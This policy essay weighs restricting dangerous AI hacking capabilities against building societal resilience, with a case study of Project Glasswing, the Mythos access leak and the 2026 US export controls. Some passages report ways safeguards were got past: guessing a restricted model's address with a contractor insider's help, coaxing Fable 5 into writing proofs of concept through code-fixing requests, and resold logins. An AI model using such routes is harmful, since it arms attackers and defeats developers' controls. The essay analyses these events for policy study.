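Software security also has defenses that are safe to share. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, is becoming more important as companies have less time to install fixes. Knowing how multifactor authentication works doesn't help a criminal much. The conflict between spreading defenses and limiting danger therefore arises mainly with AI tools whose defensive skills can also be used to attack.

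### The case for nonproliferation

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage can restrain powerful states, but they consider terrorists and small rogue states too unpredictable to deter. They want governments to limit what these groups can do by keeping dangerous AI capabilities, weights, methods or chips from spreading (nonproliferation). They propose doing this through chip security, information security and safeguards on AI models.

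Chip security would treat advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit data centers to confirm the chips were still there. Chips could also use signal delays to estimate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, and lock themselves if someone had smuggled them abroad.

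Hendrycks and colleagues propose information security that would protect weights and research ideas from well-funded terrorists and from employees who might leak them on principle, but they don't aim to stop a superpower's spies. They say that could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. They worry more about a company publishing dangerous weights than about China stealing them, and propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

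Safeguards would include training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering requests and answers, and checking customers' identities. A virologist who passed the checks could get help that was unavailable to anonymous users. These safeguards would let some defenders use a dangerous capability without giving it to everyone, as long as the model's weights stay with the developer.

Hendrycks and colleagues justify their focus on chips by citing a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train models and their performance. This supports the claim that a group with more chips can build better models, but it doesn't show that a particular dangerous capability will always need as many chips as it did at first.

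### Toner's reply

Toner agrees that AI could soon help people attack power grids or release new diseases, and that society is not ready. But she thinks trying to keep such capabilities from people indefinitely is the wrong goal, because the level of capability to be blocked stays fixed while more people can afford it each year. A government can find out who is building the most powerful AI by watching the largest data centers. To stop novices from getting AI's help in making smallpox, it would have to watch everyone who can afford a model good enough to provide that help.

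She compares this to a world in which building a bomb took less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin by guarding a few enrichment plants but end up suspecting anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner would rather use the adaptation buffer to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could train the companies that run power and water systems, help build the newest AI into widely used security software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. She supports temporary limits, such as keeping new models private for a while, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts of dangerous capabilities also lengthen it by letting preparations start earlier.

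Her argument covers people misusing AI but not AI systems escaping human control. Societies have adapted to many new weapons, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. Adaptation could also fail against misuse. Defenders might not have enough time if several new threats arrived within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly made models that people had already downloaded much better at hacking.

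### From $100 million to $100,000

Suppose a developer spends $100 million to give a model a dangerous capability, and the cost of reproducing it then falls by a factor of *r* each year. The cost reaches $100,000, which a small criminal group might afford, after ln 1,000 / ln *r* years. This takes about 3.9 years if the cost falls sixfold a year, and three years if it falls tenfold. At the sixfold rate, a group that could spend $10 million would wait only about 1.3 years.

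Estimates of the real rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about sixfold a year. Its direct comparisons of individual models give yearly reductions in training computation from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but it calls this method quite unreliable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a slower estimate from 231 language models, in which the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers a rate of about 3.5-fold a year from the length of tasks that models can complete. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

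| Yearly reduction | Basis | Time from $100 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 7.0 years |
| 3.5-fold | Length of tasks models can complete | 5.5 years |
| 6-fold | Scores across many benchmarks | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | Direct comparison of individual models | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | Highest published estimate | 1.7 years |

These rates measure computation. Costs in dollars should fall somewhat faster because chips also improve, but in one early case they fell more slowly than the sixfold rate. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth as much. That is a fall of about 3.2-fold a year, and at that rate the interval in the earlier example would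 be six years.

A small group may also benefit less than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more when developers use more computing power. The sixfold and tenfold rates are therefore plausible but could be too high for a group training models on a few chips.

An attacker who can obtain a finished model doesn't have to train one. If a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model after six months, the buffer lasts six months instead of 3.9 years. A thief who posts stolen weights online also ends the buffer early. If the thief keeps the weights private, the buffer ends only for the thief's group, but defenders may not know that it has ended.

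After that, attackers pay only to run the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that one attempt at a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. The cheapest model also got less far in the attack.

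Keeping weights private can therefore preserve up to 3.9 years of buffer in the sixfold example. To keep the capability from small groups after that, a government would have to watch anyone who could spend $100,000 on computing, and two years later, anyone who could spend about $2,800.

### How long the buffer has been in practice

In software security, developers have published capable models long before costs would have fallen enough for a small group to afford the same capability. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

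The size of the gap depends on the test used to measure it. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. A government that relied on public tests might conclude that the buffer had ended when several months of it remained.

GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Claude Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had delayed publishing the weights because of the risk. This voluntary delay had already lengthened the buffer a little.

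Attackers may not use a new capability immediately. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed in early October that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. In November CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some using cheap open models. The agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

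Many organizations are too slow to make good use of a short buffer. Axios reports that companies took a median of 43 days to fix critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before, while one attacker needed nine hours to build an attack after a flaw became public. Suppose defenders need two months to find the flaws in a widely used program, one month to write fixes and 43 days to install them. The median company would then need about four and a half months, so a four-month buffer would be too short. A seven-month buffer would leave only about half of companies with more than two months to spare.

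### Reducing the harm after a capability spreads

Bernardi and colleagues use the term societal adaptation for measures that reduce the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They compare it to adapting to climate change instead of cutting emissions. Adaptation can make an attack harder or riskier to attempt, make it less likely to succeed, or limit the damage if it does. To protect a power grid, for example, governments could agree to prosecute hackers across borders, companies could share information about threats, and grid operators could keep spare equipment and plan rapid repairs.

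Suppose measures at each of these three stages reduce the expected harm by 30%, leaving about 34% of the original harm (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343). Suppose also that restricting access to a model prevents 90% of the harm by itself. Restriction works better than adaptation until somebody publishes an equally capable model, after which it prevents nothing. With the release, a country that had both would go from 3.4% of the original harm to 34%, whereas a country that had relied on restriction alone would go from 10% to 100%.

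The percentages are invented, and Bernardi and colleagues do not measure how well any of their proposals work. The example also assumes that the restriction doesn't interfere with adaptation, which would be false if the restriction kept the best tools from the people strengthening the grid. Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI, which they think will become less feasible as more people can afford to develop dangerous models.

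### The costs of extraordinary intervention

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should prioritize resilience (society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm) over controls on AI companies. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it targets harms that have not happened yet, burdens people who did not cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Serious nonproliferation would tend to do all three. It would require licenses for new models, limits on open weights, and perhaps restrictions on customers' access to models that companies host themselves.

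They point out that governments have often wanted such powers over new technology. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower law that covered people who knowingly helped with a crime. They also cite American restrictions on encryption, the technology that later made online banking and shopping possible.

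Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of resilience is a set of older programs that automatically search for software flaws. These have outperformed people at parts of the work for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them widely and had an advantage because they could examine their own systems more closely than an outsider could. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore doubt that AI's added ability justifies extraordinary controls.

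The comparison is incomplete because finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Attackers used to need considerable skill to turn flaws into a working attack, but GLM-5.3 combined several flaws into a working attack in Epoch AI's tests. This could help unskilled attackers more than it helps defenders who already employ experts. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as early internet worms did, and that schools, hospitals and small agencies are at real risk.

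Their argument about brittleness is stronger. Nonproliferation relies on a single barrier, so one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it everywhere at once, whereas resilience relies on many separate defenses that are unlikely to fail together. But resilience needs money and work from many institutions, which they concede the US government is bad at organizing. Restricting a few companies is easier. The realistic comparison is therefore between flawed restrictions and underfunded resilience. A country that does little about resilience has more reason to want restrictions.

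### When temporary limits help defenders

A temporary limit helps defenders if it delays attackers more. This is easiest when a few organizations can protect many others. If Firefox's developers fix a flaw, its 200 million users get the fix without using the model that found it. Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, relied on this advantage. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, so that attackers get less warning.

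The arrangement works less well for hospitals with old or custom-built software that no outside company maintains, because somebody has to run the model on each hospital's own systems. A vetted security firm could do this for many hospitals, so the developer would have fewer users to monitor. But the hospitals would need money to hire the firm and staff to install its fixes.

A limit also has to cover whoever would otherwise release the capability first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese companies improving the hacking skills of open-weight models while some American companies slowed their releases. The US government's voluntary testing framework doesn't cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026). If an American company withheld a model for a year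 but an equally capable one became freely available after five months, the limit would mainly hinder law-abiding users for the remaining seven months.

Open models can help those users. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points can be true. Everyone gets access to a published model at once, but the people best able to use it benefit first, and Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most hospitals.

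Lawmakers could end each limit when an open-weight model matched the restricted model's score on tests like AISI's. Officials could still restrict the next, more capable model, and the one after that, so a series of temporary limits might become the permanent expansion of government power that Kapoor and Narayanan fear. Requiring a new vote for each extension would at least make that expansion visible.

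A longer limit on access may be reasonable for models that could help someone engineer a pandemic. New vaccines and equipment stockpiles take longer to prepare than a software update, and one successful attacker is enough if the virus spreads by itself. Masks and disease monitoring can be distributed freely in the meantime, and virologists who pass identity checks could keep using the restricted models. The limit would mainly hurt students and independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them.

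## Project Glasswing and the 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

In April 2026, Project Glasswing applied a temporary limit of this kind, giving only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. It is the best-documented attempt so far to give defenders a dangerous tool before attackers have one, because Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find. It also shows what can happen when a restricted model leaks and when a government cuts off defenders' access.

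### Who got access

Anthropic launched the program on April 7 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

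Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it judged that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably stop people from using such skills for attacks, so it gave access to organizations whose repairs would protect many others.

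This left out most organizations that run software but don't write it. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* mentions schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford the best defenses, and European governments that had no say. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in late April that the US cyber defense agency, CISA, also lacked access, although security teams at infrastructure companies have often looked to it for information about threats. The Trump administration reportedly opposed a plan to give another 70 organizations access.

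On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organizations. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The program then had roughly 200 members, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools.

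### More flaws than people could fix

According to Anthropic's May 22 progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the original partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software in the project's first weeks. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Few of the suspected flaws in those projects had led to a repair.

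| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed at that severity | 1,094 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Outside security firms did most of the assessment. They found that 1,587 of the 1,752 flaws were real, though about 500 of those were less serious than the model had estimated. Not all of the 530 come from the 1,094, because Anthropic sent some flaws straight to maintainers who had asked for unchecked reports. Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws they knew about, or about 1% of the serious flaws the model suspected.

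The model could search for flaws around the clock, but people had to do most of the remaining work. Somebody had to reproduce each flaw, check whether a fix already existed and write a report. A maintainer then had to design a fix that didn't break anything else and release it. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The number of patches in May was low partly because of timing. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days before the details of a flaw become public, and most of that period remained. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, gives the May totals for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals, which show whether maintainers caught up.

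| Flaws of every severity in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of known patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing new. They will not fix everything, because some reports are mistaken and some flaws are too minor. Anthropic had sent 63% of the reports without an independent check, so maintainers had to check those themselves.

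Outsiders have questioned the quality of these findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck in September, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger listed 202. Anthropic reports that 94% of the flaws its partner firms reviewed were real, but according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

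The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding instead. Once the details are released, outsiders can use the hash to check whether Anthropic has altered them. Until then, they can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious, or even real.

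Companies that owned their code fixed flaws much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that used a less capable public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. These companies had paid engineers who could change the code without waiting for anyone else.

The benefit of admitting another user therefore depends on whether that user can fix flaws. Suppose a project's volunteers can fix five flaws a month and receive 20 reports. If twice as many people scan the code, the volunteers might receive 40 reports, but they would still fix only five, leaving 35 in inboxes that a thief might read. By contrast, a company that makes control software for water plants could both find and fix flaws in its own product. For volunteer projects, paying engineers to write and test patches would probably do more good than giving more people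 the model. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

### The leak on launch day

A small group on a private Discord channel that gathers information about unreleased AI models reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg first reported the access two weeks later. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models and had help from a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group knew the pattern from data hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

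The group used the model through the contractor's systems. Anthropic said it had no evidence that anyone had gone beyond those systems or affected its own. The reports do not mention stolen weights, so Anthropic could still shut the group out. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that the group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access but do not show everything it did with the model.

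Choosing Glasswing's members more carefully would not have prevented this leak, because the group got in through a contractor. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable, since thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. Even a small program can have many users. If a program had 50 members with 100 users each, and each user had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be 39%. With 200 members, it would be 86%.

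Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access, but this is a guess. It is more troubling that the group reportedly still had access two weeks after the launch. The leak did no known harm, mainly because the group seems to have been curious rather than malicious.

### The June export controls

By June Anthropic had two newer models with similar capabilities. Mythos 5 was for selected users, while Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger safeguards. Officials in Washington were already losing confidence in Anthropic's choice of users. Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, relays a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, then learned that Anthropic had given access to about 50 more. Anthropic reportedly took several days to name them.

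SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, was one of Glasswing's new members. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the White House had Anthropic revoke the company's access over alleged ties to China. SK Telecom denies the ties and employed seven people in China, but its parent group has large interests there. SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, had received access in the same expansion. Anthropic and the White House both wanted to keep attackers out, but they disagreed about which defenders could be trusted with access.

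A separate discovery at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, led to the export controls. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that this let the model write proofs of concept, which are short programs that demonstrate a flaw. Security teams use them to confirm that a flaw is real and that a fix works, but an attacker can adapt one for use in an attack.

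On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

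Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's findings, also described the prompts as defensive work. She argued that no fix could block them without making the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders could not judge whether officials knew of something worse.

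The order was also much broader than its stated legal basis. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that one of the rules the order cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the license requirement applied to foreigners from every country. An order limited to those services, with time for Anthropic to check its customers, might have spared most defenders.

The government restored access in two stages.

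| Period | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 to June 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to June 30 | More than 100 approved American companies and agencies | No customers |
| From July 1 | Its earlier users | The public worldwide |

*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that the June 26 permission also covered the approved organizations' foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes this partial return as similar to Anthropic's own approach in April. By June 30, when the government lifted the remaining controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on rules for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports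 that the government can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

### What the shutdown cost defenders

The order cut off some of the US government's own defenders from Mythos 5. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). An editor at The Economist, citing a US official, wrote that these included teams that test the agency's internal networks by trying to break into them. *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Park, 2026) reports that the order also affected South Korean agencies and companies that had only just joined Glasswing.

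Other defenders lost much less because they could continue much of their work with an older version. Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed that they could still use an older preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access, according to heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. The NSA may also have kept earlier versions.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that the order shortened the already shrinking time available to build defenses. She also warned that a broad ban on foreigners could split up security teams and slow their repairs. These are informed judgments about likely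 harm, but neither she nor the letter's organizers pointed to an attack that succeeded because a defender had lost the model.

The signatories weakened their own case by adding that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If other available models were nearly as good, defenders could switch to them and lose little. But attackers could switch too, so the order would have prevented little harm. The better the Mythos-class models were than the alternatives, the more the order could have hindered both defenders and attackers.

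The backlog of repairs also limited the harm from the shutdown. Volunteer maintainers who already had over a thousand unpatched reports did not need more in June. The shutdown did more harm to companies with engineers ready to fix their own code, especially those that used Mythos to write the patches. An organization with no older version to fall back on lost 18 days, about 15% of the roughly four months between Mythos Preview's launch and the release of the comparable open-weight model GLM-5.3.

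The order may do more lasting damage by changing what companies and governments expect. Cybersecurity experts told Axios that AI companies might remove skills that defenders rely on to avoid provoking another shutdown. A legal expert told Bloomberg Government that companies might become less willing to volunteer their models for government testing. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. If other governments reach the same conclusion, a control meant to keep a capability from spreading could lead more countries to develop it.

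On October 6, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a program with three levels of access, replacing the earlier choice between admitting and excluding an organization. Security teams apply for the level that suits their work, so a hospital's team might get help with patching without access to every capability a professional tester needs. This could reduce the damage from a leak at the lower levels, but Anthropic still has to decide whom to trust, and the government can still overrule it.

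### Attacks since September

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency told CyberScoop that attackers were using illegally resold access to closed models as well as cheap open models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, though the agency did not consider them novel.

There was a similar change in other countries. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. The reports may outnumber the break-ins, since one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many companies to file reports. On December 5, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that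 AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

Restrictions on Anthropic could not keep attackers from downloading other companies' open models. Identity checks also fail if a customer passes them and then sells the login, as resold access shows. The Discord group gained access in a somewhat similar way, with help from someone who had legitimate access.

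Withholding Mythos Preview may still have helped, despite the rise. Without the restriction, attackers could have had the model in April, before Firefox's developers and Glasswing's other members had fixed the flaws it found. The attacks might then have begun earlier or done more damage. Nobody can observe that alternative, but if the restriction delayed attackers until GLM-5.3 came out, one would expect an increase after August.

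The timing doesn't prove that it did. The British agency saw familiar techniques and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks, so many attackers may have been using weaker models available long before. If so, neither Glasswing nor the June order had much to do with the rise, and organizations could have protected themselves by installing updates promptly and requiring multifactor authentication. But the agency can describe only the attacks it knows about, and it is less likely to know about those that use a rare, undiscovered flaw.

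Investigators could learn more by recording which model an attacker used, how the attacker obtained it and whether a patch for the flaw already existed. If most attackers used open models against flaws that had long had patches available, governments should focus on getting updates installed faster. If many used resold access to find new flaws, governments should put more effort into tighter control of customers' accounts.
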